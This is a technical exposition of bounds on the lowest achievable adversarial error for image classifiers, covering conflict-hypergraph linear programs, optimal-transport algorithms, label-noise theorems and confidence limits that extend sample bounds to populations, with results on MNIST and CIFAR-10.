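Suppose a point a conflicts with two points b and c of the other class, and all three are equally likely. The number of errors is lowest when q_a = 0 and q_b = q_c = 1, but the cross-entropy is then infinite. The cross-entropy is lowest, at 0.64, when q_a = 1/3 and q_b = q_c = 2/3. Choosing the more probable label at every input then gives one error in three, which is the minimum possible error rate.

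The algorithm starts with the guess that every point in a class has the same q_v, equal to that class's share of the data. A maximum-flow calculation either proves the guess correct or splits the points into two groups. If it splits them, the algorithm repeats the procedure on each group. In the example with a, b and c, the first guess is correct. On CIFAR-10, the algorithm was up to 3,000 times as fast as a general-purpose solver.

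With 5,000 images per class, the bound for classes 3 and 7 rose above zero only at budgets of about 3 on MNIST and 4 on CIFAR-10. The table compares the bound with training results for Fashion-MNIST. A classifier that always gives both labels equal probability has a cross-entropy of 0.693.

| Training method, Fashion-MNIST | Cross-entropy at ε = 4.6 | Cross-entropy at ε = 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with the given labels | 0.349 | 0.451 |
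| Adversarial training with adjusted optimal probabilities as labels | 0.326 | 0.419 |
| Lower bound | 0.305 | 0.401 |

The trained networks came fairly close to the lowest cross-entropy on these training images but were much further from the lowest number of errors. On CIFAR-10, both gaps were large. Training does not fully minimise cross-entropy, so using it as the training loss cannot explain the whole gap in errors.

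### A linear program for many classes

With more than two classes, three or more points can conflict at once. Dai and colleagues record all these conflicts in a conflict hypergraph, whose hyperedges can join more than two points. A hyperedge is any set of points with different labels whose ε-balls share a point, and a single point also counts as a hyperedge. The lowest adversarial error comes from a linear program:

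maximise the sum of p_v q_v over all points, subject to q_v ≥ 0 for every point, and the sum of q_v over each hyperedge ≤ 1

The lowest adversarial error on the dataset is 1 minus this maximum.

To prove that the bound is exact for soft classifiers, Dai and colleagues build a classifier from any q that satisfies the constraints. At an input z, the classifier gives each label the largest q_v of any point with that label within ε of z, or 0 if there is none. The points that supply these values have different labels and all lie within ε of z, so they form a hyperedge and their values sum to at most 1. The classifier can give any remaining probability to an arbitrary label.

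Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. Here, the dual assigns each hyperedge e a weight z_e ≥ 0 and minimises the total weight, subject to the constraint that the weights of the hyperedges containing each point v add up to at least p_v. With two classes, this is a weighted form of the matching problem. The weights describe an attack that moves the points of a hyperedge to the same place.

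The dual is useful when a solver runs out of time, because the adversarial error is at least 1 minus the total of any weights that meet the conditions, even if they are not optimal. An unfinished solution for q does not give a lower bound, because a better q might have a lower error.

### Three points in a triangle

If three equally likely points of different classes form an equilateral triangle with side s, the smallest ball enclosing any two has radius s/2, and the smallest ball enclosing all three has radius s/√3. Each pair therefore conflicts when s ≤ 2ε, but all three conflict together only when s ≤ √3ε, or about 1.73ε.

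| Side of the triangle | Conflicts | Lowest error, soft classifiers | Lowest error, ordinary classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| s > 2ε | None | 0 | 0 |
| √3 × ε < s ≤ 2ε | Three pairs | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| s ≤ √3 × ε | Three pairs and the triple | 2/3 | 2/3 |

If only the pairs conflict, the constraints are q₁ + q₂ ≤ 1, q₁ + q₃ ≤ 1 and q₂ + q₃ ≤ 1. Adding them gives q₁ + q₂ + q₃ ≤ 3/2. Since each point has probability 1/3, the probability of a correct answer is at most 1/2, and setting every q to 1/2 achieves this. In the dual, putting weight 1/6 on each pair gives every point a total weight of 1/3, and the pair weights sum to 1/2. If the triple also conflicts, then q₁ + q₂ + q₃ ≤ 1, so the probability of a correct answer is at most 1/3 and the lowest error is 2/3.

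An ordinary classifier gives each input a single label, so it can be right on only one point of each pair, and therefore on only one of the three, even if the triple does not conflict. With three or more classes, finding the lowest error of an ordinary classifier is NP-hard, while the linear program for soft classifiers is easier to solve once the conflicts are listed. With two classes, ordinary and soft classifiers have the same lowest error.

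The triple conflict matters only if no point has a probability above 1/2. If the probabilities were 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, always answering with the first point's label would give the lowest possible error, 0.4, with or without the triple conflict.

### Ignoring the larger conflicts

A full list of conflicts can be too long to enumerate. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes, which gives 1.1 billion pairs and 15 trillion triples whose labels all differ. In most of these, the images are too far apart to conflict when ε is small, but the number of conflicts grows quickly with ε.

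Truncation keeps only the conflicts with at most L points. This removes constraints from the linear program, so the maximum probability of a correct answer can only rise and the lower bound on error can only fall. The bound remains valid but may be loose. With L = 2, the bound is 1/2 for every triangle with s ≤ 2ε, although the lowest possible error is 2/3 when all three points also conflict together.

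*An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) limits how much the lower bound can fall when conflicts of more than L points are ignored. In the dual, a conflict of k points with weight w can be replaced by smaller conflicts with total weight (k/L)w. The loss is therefore at most the sum of (k/L − 1)w over the conflicts larger than L in an optimal solution. In the triangle, the triple has k = 3 and w = 1/3, so truncation to pairs loses at most (3/2 − 1)/3 = 1/6, which equals the difference between the full bound of 2/3 and the pairwise bound of 1/2. Calculating the limit exactly requires the full solution, but the formula shows that truncation loses little when the best attack rarely uses large conflicts.

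On CIFAR-10 at ε = 3, Dai and colleagues found three million three-image conflicts and ten million four-image conflicts, but including them did not change the bound. A three-image conflict raises the bound only if the pairwise solution breaks its constraint, as it does in the triangle, where every q is 1/2. At small budgets, the pairwise solution gives most images a q close to 0 or 1. A three-image conflict whose values are 0, 0 and 1 already satisfies its constraint.

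The table shows the running times that Dai and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 at ε = 4, using ten processors.

| Calculation | Running time |
|---|---|
| Lower bound from pairs | 3.1 minutes |
| Lower bound from conflicts of up to three images | 2.9 hours |
| Lower bound from conflicts of up to four images | Unfinished after a day |
| Lower bound from separate two-class problems | 5.5 minutes |
| Caro–Wei upper bound | 3.2 minutes |

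The lower bound from separate two-class problems is valid but looser. One way to calculate it is to divide the ten classes into five pairs and solve each pair separately. No image belongs to two pairs, so the errors add up. If the classes are equally large, the bound is the average of the five results, and the best division is the one with the highest average. On MNIST, the digits 4 and 9 conflict far more than most pairs, and so do 7 and 9. But each division can pair 9 with only one other digit, so it leaves out many conflicts. More general versions average over several divisions, but they still cannot count both sets of conflicts in full.

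### An upper bound on the lowest error

An upper bound on the lowest possible error can show whether including larger conflicts would be worthwhile. Dai and colleagues derive one by generalising the Caro–Wei theorem, which is about sets of points in a graph with no edges between them. A classifier can label every point in such a set correctly under attack, because none of these points conflict.

Their proof chooses the set at random. Give each point a weight w_v, then repeatedly draw points with probability proportional to their weights. Keep a point if the process draws it before any point that conflicts with it. The chance of keeping v is w_v divided by the total weight of v and the points that conflict with it. Some set must do at least as well as the average, so

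lowest adversarial error ≤ 1 − sum of p_v × w_v / (w_v + weights of the points that conflict with v)

In the example with ten numbers, equal weights give an upper bound of 0.233, close to the exact value of 0.2. Better weights give a tighter bound, and Dai and colleagues take their weights from the pairwise linear program.

At small budgets, the upper bound almost equals the pairwise lower bound on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, so including conflicts among three or more samples could hardly raise the lower bound. The upper bound rises sharply from about ε = 3 on MNIST and ε = 4.5 on CIFAR-10. Beyond these budgets, the bounds leave a wide range of possible values for the lowest error.

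### The gap between trained models and the bound

Dai and colleagues could solve the full linear program for three MNIST classes, the digits 1, 4 and 7. With 1,000 training images per class, they found the following values.

| ε | Lowest possible adversarial error |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.2% |
| 2.5 | 1.9% |
| 3.0 | 8.8% |
| 3.5 | 22.8% |
| 4.0 | 40.8% |

An l2 perturbation of size 3 can switch nine pixels from black to white, and one of size 4 can switch 16. At ε = 4, every classifier fails on at least 40% of these images. Including triple conflicts visibly changed the result only when the error was above about 40%.

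The bound is much less informative at the budgets researchers normally use. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from an image to its nearest neighbour in another class is between 8.2 and 10.9, depending on the class. Two images conflict only if they are at most 2ε apart, so a typical image has no conflicts until ε is above 4. Dai and colleagues report a lower bound of 0 at ε = 1 and ε = 2. The bound must also be 0 at ε = 0.5, so conflicts between the training images explain none of the top RobustBench classifier's adversarial error, which is at least 15.03% at that budget.

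Other evidence suggests that training is partly responsible for the gap. Dai and colleagues trained a large network on three CIFAR-10 classes with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. Its adversarial error on the training images was still about 60% at a perturbation budget where the lower bound was close to zero. A classifier that always gave the same answer would have an error of 66.7%. They measured both the network's error and the lower bound on the training data, so a shortage of training images cannot explain the difference. The network may be unable to represent a good enough classifier, or the training method may fail to find one.

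Dai and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the gap. Larger networks clearly helped only at ε = 1, the smallest budget they tested. They also removed the training images that even the optimal classifier did not always classify correctly, because these might have disrupted training. At ε = 3, removing them increased the error over all the training images from 57% to 64%.

They also compared the bound with the best certified models on a public leaderboard, which had errors of 60% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 and 27% on MNIST at ε = 1.52. These figures are upper bounds, so part of the gap may come from loose certificates. They are also out of date. In the more recent comparison by Lin and colleagues, UCAN certified 74% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 1, so its error is at most 26%. Dai and colleagues state that the lower bound on MNIST at ε = 2 is 0, but their results for the digits 1, 4 and 7 on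 the full training set imply at least 0.14% for all ten digits.

A lower bound of zero on adversarial error does not show that a useful robust classifier exists, since nearest-neighbour classification can reach zero adversarial error on the training images and still do badly on new ones. A bound on the sample also may not hold for the population.

### Optimal-transport algorithms for many classes

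García Trillos and colleagues extend the transport approach to many classes. The attacker tries to move the classes so that their probability overlaps as much as possible. The general form of this problem, multimarginal optimal transport, is NP-hard, but a small attack budget and truncation leave far fewer combinations of points to consider.

The algorithm first lists the conflicts in order of size. Every subset of a conflict is also a conflict, so the algorithm considers three points only if at least two of their three pairs conflict. It then checks whether the balls around the three points have a common point, and continues in the same way up to size L.

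They then solve the resulting linear program, which is equivalent to the dual of Dai and colleagues, or approximate it with Sinkhorn's algorithm. The Sinkhorn version adds an entropy term to the objective, which makes the solution smooth and allows simple repeated updates. Each update chooses the class whose weights are furthest from the required values and rescales those weights. The amount of computation is proportional to the number of conflicts and to 1/δ², where δ is the allowed error. With n points in each of K classes, truncation reduces the worst-case number of conflicts from about nᴷ to about nᴸ.

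Dai and colleagues object that the Sinkhorn bounds are only approximate. This matters if the algorithm stops before its weights match the probabilities of the data points. García Trillos and colleagues therefore add a rounding step that corrects the weights. Any set of weights that matches these probabilities gives a valid lower bound, because it satisfies the dual constraints. García Trillos and colleagues suggest that an analyst who needs only the error bound can skip this step because it hardly changes the result. An analyst who wants a proven bound should keep the step and round to the original probabilities.

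Each dataset in the experiments had 100 images in each of ten classes. The bounds from pairs and from conflicts of up to three images were nearly identical when the adversarial error was below 30%. This agrees with Dai and colleagues' results, although 1,000 images are too few to show how the Sinkhorn algorithm performs on a full dataset.

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends the method to cross-entropy and other losses for any number of classes. For a fixed budget ε, the constraints stay the same and only the objective changes. In the triangle, the lowest cross-entropy is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 when only the pairs conflict and ln 3 ≈ 1.10 when the triple does too. Truncation still gives a valid lower bound. The paper also studies a family of losses that ranges from the error count to cross-entropy,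 which lets analysts use algorithms for fair resource allocation under linear constraints.

### Classifiers that fit mislabelled examples

A stronger bound is possible for classifiers that fit every training label, including wrong ones. Suppose each training label is wrong with probability ν, independently of the others, and that N balls of radius ε/2, each containing inputs of only one class, cover most of the probability mass. Since any two points in a ball are at most ε apart, one mislabelled training example makes every input in its ball vulnerable.

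It remains to calculate how many training examples make it likely that every ball contains a mislabelled one. Let b be the smallest probability of any ball. A new training example falls in a given ball and has a wrong label with probability at least bν. The chance that this happens for none of n examples is at most (1 − bν)ⁿ ≤ e^(−nbν). The chance that at least one of the N balls has no mislabelled example is therefore at most N e^(−nbν). This is no larger than a chosen failure probability δ when

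n ≥ ln(N/δ) / (bν)

For 1,000 balls of probability 0.001, 5% label noise and 95% confidence, the formula gives ln(20,000)/0.00005, or about 198,000 examples. Each ball then contains about ten mislabelled examples on average. With 20,000 examples, each ball would contain one mislabelled example on average, but about 37% of the balls would contain none. If the balls do not overlap, they contain all the probability, so with 95% confidence every classifier that fits the training labels has an adversarial error of 100%.

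Paleka and Sanyal attribute this version to earlier work and object that real data may not contain such balls. Their own theorem does not require each ball to have a minimum probability or to contain only one class. If the N balls cover a region with probability P, it requires

n ≥ 8N/(Pν) × ln(2N/δ)

and guarantees an adversarial error of at least P/4. The guarantee is lower because the proof uses only balls with enough probability and counts the errors on only one class. In the example, the number of training examples rises to 1.7 million and the guaranteed error falls to 25%.

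Real images require far more examples because each small ball contains few images. At ε = 0.5, the balls have a radius of 0.25, and on CIFAR-10 almost every image would need its own ball. Even 50,000 balls would not be enough, because most new photographs would fall outside them. If they were enough, and were equally likely, the first formula would still require 13.8 million examples, 276 times the size of the training set. For MNIST, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that covering every possible image for an l∞ budget of 0.2 would require more than 10⁷⁸⁴ examples. An l2 ball is smaller than an l∞ ball with the same radius, so the number for l2 would be at least as large.

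The theorem can still be useful if part of the data is tightly clustered. If a single ball of radius ε/2 contains 10% of the probability, about 5,900 examples with 5% label noise guarantee an adversarial error of at least 2.5%, again with 95% confidence.

A better proof could not always remove the large sample requirement. Paleka and Sanyal consider data spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, where a simple rule determines the correct labels. They prove that, for large d, some classifier can fit 1.01ᵈ examples, including those with wrong labels, and still have an adversarial error close to zero. The examples are so far apart that the classifier can confine each error to a tiny region that an attacker can almost never reach. For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072, so 1.01ᵈ is about 19 trillion.

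Neural networks become vulnerable with far fewer examples. Paleka and Sanyal cite experiments in which label noise clearly increased adversarial error with only 50,000 MNIST training images. They conclude that the explanation must involve the data or how networks learn, since a network may spread the effect of a wrong label well beyond the mislabelled example. Their experiments also suggest that human labelling mistakes are less harmful than the same number of random ones. The bound does not apply to networks that do not fit the wrong labels, and earlier work they cite found that adversarial training often produces such networks.

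## Extending a bound from the sample to unseen data

Users of a classifier need a bound that holds for new inputs, but covers and conflicts are computed from a finite dataset. Extending the bound to new inputs can fail completely. For example, balls of radius 0 around each of 50,000 photographs contain the whole dataset, but a new photograph almost never falls inside one.

More sensible covers have a milder form of the same bias, because the analyst fits the balls to accidents of the sample. Suppose an analyst fixes b centres in advance, assigns each of n points to the nearest centre with its label, and gives each ball the smallest radius that contains its assigned points. The balls then contain all n points. A new point from the same source falls outside them only if it is farther from its centre than every other point assigned to that centre. At most b of the n + 1 points can be farthest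 in this way, so the probability is at most b/(n + 1). For 50,000 points, this bound is 1% with 500 balls and 60% with 30,000. The bound no longer applies if the same points are also used to choose the centres.

### Counting on a second sample

The remedy is to count on points that had no influence on the model or the balls:

1. Place the balls using the first sample, certify the model at their centres, and change nothing afterwards.
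2. Draw m new labelled points independently from the population of interest.
3. Call a new point safe if it lies at distance d from a correctly predicted centre with the same label, and d + ε is at most that centre's certified radius.
4. Count the k points that are not safe, and calculate an upper confidence limit for their probability.

Since the balls no longer change, each new point is unsafe with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. The number of unsafe points, k, therefore follows a binomial distribution. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a count of k or lower has a 5% probability. The adversarial error in the population is at most p, so the limit applies to it too. If 4,000 of 10,000 new points are unsafe, the limit is 40.8%.

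The calculation is easiest when no new points lie outside the balls. Suppose this is true of a sample of 10,000. If the uncovered share of the population were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)^10,000. Setting that to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.03%, so the uncovered share is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to points outside the balls, and points inside a ball that fails the certification test still count as possible errors.

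The second sample needs labels and distances to the centres, but no new certificates. It can also be used to bound the error for every budget ε at once. Each new point inherits a certified radius, and the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits how far the observed distribution of these radii can be from the true one. With 10,000 points, adding 1.2 percentage points to the observed unsafe share at every ε gives upper bounds that all hold together with 95% confidence.

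With randomised smoothing, the certificates may also fail. If the certificates at all centres hold simultaneously with 99% confidence and the binomial limit holds with 95% confidence, both hold with at least 94% confidence.

### A region and its expansion need separate limits

For the concentration function h, the analyst fixes a region and counts the new points in its expansion. Mahloujifar and colleagues found 20 balls for MNIST at ε = 1.58. The expansion of these balls contains 2.19% of the 10,000 test images, so the 95% interval for the expansion's true probability is roughly 1.9% to 2.5%.

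The upper end of this interval is an upper bound on h(1%, 1.58) only if the region has a probability of at least 1%, because the function considers only such regions. The region contains 1.07% of the test images, but its true probability could be below 1%. A valid statement therefore combines a lower limit on the region's probability with an upper limit on the probability of its expansion. In the table, each limit has 97.5% confidence, so both hold with at least 95% confidence.

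| Dataset | ε | Region, test share | Region, lower limit | Expansion, test share | Expansion, upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.58 | 1.07% | 0.88% | 2.19% | 2.50% |
| MNIST | 4.74 | 1.07% | 0.88% | 10.09% | 10.70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.4905 | 5.14% | 4.72% | 5.83% | 6.31% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9810 | 5.12% | 4.70% | 6.56% | 7.06% |

The first row gives the bound that h(0.88%, 1.58) is at most 2.50%. Proving a bound at 1% would require a region containing about 121 of the 10,000 test images instead of 107. An analyst should therefore aim well above the required probability when placing the balls. If the region must also have a minimum label uncertainty, its average label uncertainty needs a separate lower limit.

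Counting only the points that the expansion adds gives a tighter bound. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.4905, 69 test images lie in the expansion but outside the region, so the probability of such points is at most 0.87% with 97.5% confidence. Therefore h(p, 0.4905) is at most p plus 0.87 percentage points, whatever the region's exact probability p. The top RobustBench classifier's adversarial error exceeds its clean error by 10.6 points at almost the same ε, so sampling error in the region cannot account for the difference.

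### Correcting for the choice of the number of balls

These limits assume that nobody used the test images to choose the region. If Mahloujifar and colleagues tuned the number of balls on the test set, as they did with the number of boxes for l∞, the limits in the table are too optimistic.

One correction divides the allowed failure probability by the number of candidates. Suppose an analyst tries ten values of T, the number of balls, and keeps the best. If each limit is calculated at 99.75% confidence instead of 97.5%, the limits for all ten candidates hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, so the limits for the chosen one are still valid. In the first row of the table, the lower limit falls from 0.88% to 0.80% and the upper limit rises from 2.50% to 2.63%. The analyst must count every candidate, including those left out of the published results.

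The analyst can avoid correcting for the number of candidates by choosing T on the second sample and measuring the chosen region on a third. If both samples must come from the MNIST test set, splitting it in half leaves 5,000 images for the measurement. The upper limit for an expansion containing 2.19% of them is about 2.6%, roughly the same as with the correction, but the split is safer when nobody recorded how many candidates there were.

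### Guarantees for every union of balls at once

Mahloujifar and colleagues also prove a guarantee that holds without a second sample, because it covers every region the search could have chosen. It uses a complexity penalty φ(n, δ) for a family of sets. When n points are sampled from any distribution, φ(n, δ) bounds the probability that, for some set in the family, the fraction of sample points in the set differs from the set's true probability by at least δ. A second penalty, φ_ε, gives the same kind of bound for the expansions of those sets.

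Write h_T for the concentration function restricted to unions of T balls, and ĥ_T for the same minimum calculated from sample shares. With probability at least 1 − 2(φ + φ_ε),

h_T(α − δ, ε) − δ ≤ ĥ_T(α, ε) ≤ h_T(α + δ, ε) + δ

To prove the left side, we consider the region whose expansion has the smallest sample share. The region's own sample share is at least α, so its true probability is at least α − δ, and the true probability of its expansion is at least h_T(α − δ, ε). The expansion's sample share is at most δ below its true probability. The right side follows from applying the same argument to the region whose expansion has the smallest true probability.

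Both penalties are necessary because a simple family of sets can have complicated expansions. For sets defined by neural networks, researchers have penalties for the sets but not for their expansions. For unions of T balls, the same penalty works for both, because expanding a union only adds ε to each radius and so gives another union of T balls.

In the convergence theorem, the number of balls and the sample size grow together. If there are at least T⁴ independent sample points for T balls, ĥ_T converges to h with probability 1 as T increases. The theorem assumes that h is continuous in α at the chosen value and that the space meets a technical condition the paper calls "nice". It applies to the exact minimum over all unions of T balls, which the greedy search does not compute. More careful settings reduce T⁴ to T², but convergence is slower.

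For 20 balls, T⁴ is 160,000, less than three times the size of the MNIST training set, so the theorem can look almost applicable. The penalty in its proof shows otherwise. For data in d dimensions it is

φ = 8 × exp(dT ln T ln n − nδ²/128)

The penalty is informative only when the exponent is negative. For MNIST, d = 784, and with T = 20 and δ = 0.01 this requires

n > 6.0 × 10¹⁰ × ln n

which holds from about n = 1.7 × 10¹². That is 28 million times the size of the training set, and the formula leaves out a constant that could make the number larger. The proof of the theorem sets δ = 1/T. With this choice and n = T⁴, the exponent does not become negative until T is about 140 million, when the sample has 4 × 10³² points.

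Sharper inequalities would help, but a guarantee that holds for every distribution still needs roughly dT ln T/δ² sample points, or 470 million here. For one fixed set, about 18,000 new points give the same margin with 95% confidence. The theorem therefore justifies the method in the limit of large samples, but it is the test images that support the reported figures.

Held-out points can show that one region has a small expansion, but they give no information about regions that the search missed. The uniform guarantee would rule out unions of T balls with much smaller expansions if the sample were large enough and the search exact, but regions of other shapes could still have smaller expansions.

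### Population limits for conflicts

The lowest achievable adversarial error can be higher on a sample than in the population. Suppose only one input in 1,000 has a differently labelled neighbour within 2ε. A sample of 100 points that includes one such pair gives a lower bound of 1%, even though some classifier has an adversarial error of at most 0.1% in the population. Fixing the balls and then counting the new points inside them does not solve this, because a conflict depends on which points appear together in the sample.

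A short argument provides a margin. Let f be the best classifier for the population. On the sample, f does no better than the best classifier for the sample. Since f does not depend on which points the sample contains, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far its sample error can exceed its population error. With probability at least 1 − δ,

lowest population error ≥ lowest sample error − √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

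The same margin works for bounds that ignore the larger conflicts, because they never exceed the exact sample value. For the 3,000 images of the digits 1, 4 and 7 that Dai and colleagues analysed, the margin is 2.2 percentage points at 95% confidence. If the images are independent draws, the lower bound for equally common digits falls from 8.8% to 6.6% at ε = 3, and from 40.8% to 38.6% at ε = 4. At ε = 2.5 the sample bound is only 1.9%, so subtracting the margin leaves no positive bound, but a sharper inequality for small errors still gives a lower bound of about 1.3%.

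The sample bound can also be far too low. If 10% of all labels in a two-class problem are wrong at random, every classifier has an error of at least 10% on the given labels. But if the points in a sample from this problem are all more than 2ε apart, the sample contains no conflicts and its bound is zero. A bound of zero on CIFAR-10 is therefore not evidence that the lowest error in the population is zero.

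Mahloujifar and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that Bhagoji and colleagues had calculated the optimal transport between samples without relating it to the transport between the underlying distributions. The triangle inequality shows what convergence requires. Suppose that all but a share κ of the population can be matched with the sample, so that each input is within τ of its partner and has the same label. The ball of radius ε − τ around an input then lies inside the ball of radius ε around its partner. Any classifier that is right throughout the larger ball is also right throughout the smaller one, so

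lowest population error at ε − τ ≤ lowest sample error at ε + κ

The sample bound approaches the population bound only if the sample becomes dense enough to make τ and κ small and the population bound does not jump at ε. The number of points needed grows with dimension in the same way as the number of balls in a cover.

### Measuring the distance between sample and population

Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, uses this kind of matching to bound the population loss of a given model. The distance between the sample and the population is the Wasserstein distance W, the lowest average distance over which probability must move to turn one into the other. At most a share W/τ can move further than τ. For adversarial error, the argument from the previous paragraph gives a simple version of such a bound, provided that the matching keeps labels unchanged:

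population error at ε ≤ sample error at ε + τ, plus W/τ

If W is 0.01 and τ is 0.1, this adds 10 percentage points. Chu's theorem covers more general losses, including those with no finite Lipschitz constant, and assumes that W is within a stated limit.

That assumption is the weak point for images. According to standard results that Chu cites, the required limit shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d) for n points in d dimensions. For 60,000 MNIST images this factor is 0.986, so the full training set lowers the limit by only 1.4% compared with a single image. Chu calculates 0.998 for a billion samples in 12,288 dimensions and contrasts it with 8.13 for an existing complexity term. Both numbers omit constants, so neither is an error bound. W is also at least the average distance from a new input to the nearest sample point, which for photographs is usually much larger than any certified radius.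 Chu lists the dependence on dimension as an open problem. The MNIST experiments measure how the gap between training and test accuracy changes with network size, but they don't test whether the bound is small.

Chu also gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a model's adversarial error to be at most δ. There must be a set of data points for each class such that the sets together contain at least a fraction 1 − δ of the data and the model gives the right label everywhere within ε of each set. This makes Pal and colleagues' separate necessary and sufficient conditions exact, but only on the sample. The proof uses the points on which the model is already robust as the sets, so the condition restates the sample error in terms of coverage and does not make it easier to calculate. Chu notes that searching for the sets is NP-hard.

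### Weighting regions by their share of the sample

*Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (Than, Phan and Vu, 2024) divides the input space into K regions and combines the share of the sample in each region with the model's behaviour there. This avoids measuring distances between distributions. Earlier bounds of this kind used the model's behaviour in the worst region. With the 0–1 loss, one region containing both a right and a wrong prediction raised the bound above 100%, even for the best possible classifier when classes overlap.

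Their three bounds all include an allowance for the difference between the regions' sample shares and their true probabilities. They differ in what they add to it:

- The worst-case bound adds the training error and the largest difference in loss between a training point and any other point in its region, averaged over the regions by sample share.
- The average-difference bound replaces the largest difference with the average one.
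- The average-error bound adds only the model's average error in each region, weighted by sample share.

If M regions contain at least one of the n sample points, the basic allowance for the 0–1 loss at confidence 1 − δ is

(√2 + 1) × √(M ln(2K/δ)/n) + 2M ln(2K/δ)/n

Than and colleagues tested 20 networks on ImageNet, with 1,281,167 training images, 10,000 regions and δ = 0.01. If every region contains a training image, the basic allowance is 104%, which alone makes the bound useless. They used a refined allowance of 28 to 32 percentage points, which accounts for the errors in each region. The table compares three of the networks. The last column is a 99% binomial limit calculated directly from the error on 50,000 validation images, assuming that nobody used those images to select the networks.

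| Network | Validation error | Worst-case bound | Average-difference bound | Average-error bound | Binomial limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 V1 | 30.2% | 153% | 92% | 63% | 30.7% |
| ResNet50 V1 | 23.9% | 143% | 74% | 55% | 24.3% |
| Swin Transformer B V2 | 15.9% | 134% | 55% | 44% | 16.3% |

The worst-case bound exceeded 100% for all 20 networks. A region contains 128 training images on average, and a single error among them makes the region's worst-case term 100%. The other two bounds stayed below 100% for every network, but they are not proven limits because they use average differences and errors that depend on the unknown distribution. Than and colleagues estimated these quantities from the validation images and acknowledge that the result is therefore empirical. A binomial limit computed from the same images is much tighter and requires fewer assumptions.

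Certificates could remove the need for these estimates in some regions. If a region lies inside a certified ball and all its inputs have the label that the model predicts, the average error there is zero. The theorems allow any bounded loss, so they could also apply to adversarial error, although the experiments measure only clean error. The theorems' main advantage is that the sample can include the model's training data, as long as the choice of regions does not depend on that data. When an analyst can obtain a few thousand new labelled points, counting the model's errors on them gives a better bound.

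Than and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the error of the best possible model, which would serve the same purpose as a conflict bound. Computing it requires that model's average error in each region, which nobody knows, so a conflict bound is more practical.

### Shifted populations and near-duplicates

Every confidence limit here assumes that future inputs come from the same population as the sample. This assumption seems to fail even within SVHN, where the share of test images in Mahloujifar and colleagues' regions is 14 to 19 standard errors higher than the share of training images. A confidence interval calculated from either set would badly mislead someone who used it for the other.

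If a new source supplies up to 5% of future inputs, an upper bound on the error rises by at most 5 percentage points. If every input may change a little, the Wasserstein bound applies, with the size of the shift added to W. Both corrections require an assumption about the shift that we cannot check using old data. The share of new inputs that fall outside the balls can be measured without labels and can provide a warning. We cannot use it to confirm that the bound still holds, because an input inside a ball may have a different label from the centre.

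Near-duplicates cause a failure that is harder to notice, because they raise the measured coverage above the coverage of new scenes. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 test photographs are almost identical to photographs in the first sample. If the balls cover all 1,000 but only 30% of the other 9,000, which show new scenes, the measured coverage is 37%.

Duplicates within the second sample make the confidence limits too narrow. If 10,000 video frames come from 100 independent videos, and each video's frames are either all covered or all uncovered, the sample contains only 100 independent observations. Finding no uncovered frame then limits the uncovered share to 3.0%, not 0.03%. The margin for conflict bounds also assumes independent points, so it has the same problem.

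An analyst can keep all images from one video, person or place in the same sample, and find near-copies in the second sample by their distances to the first. Whether to remove those copies depends on the intended population. If a deployed system will keep receiving images of the same scenes, the copies belong in the count at the rate they will occur.
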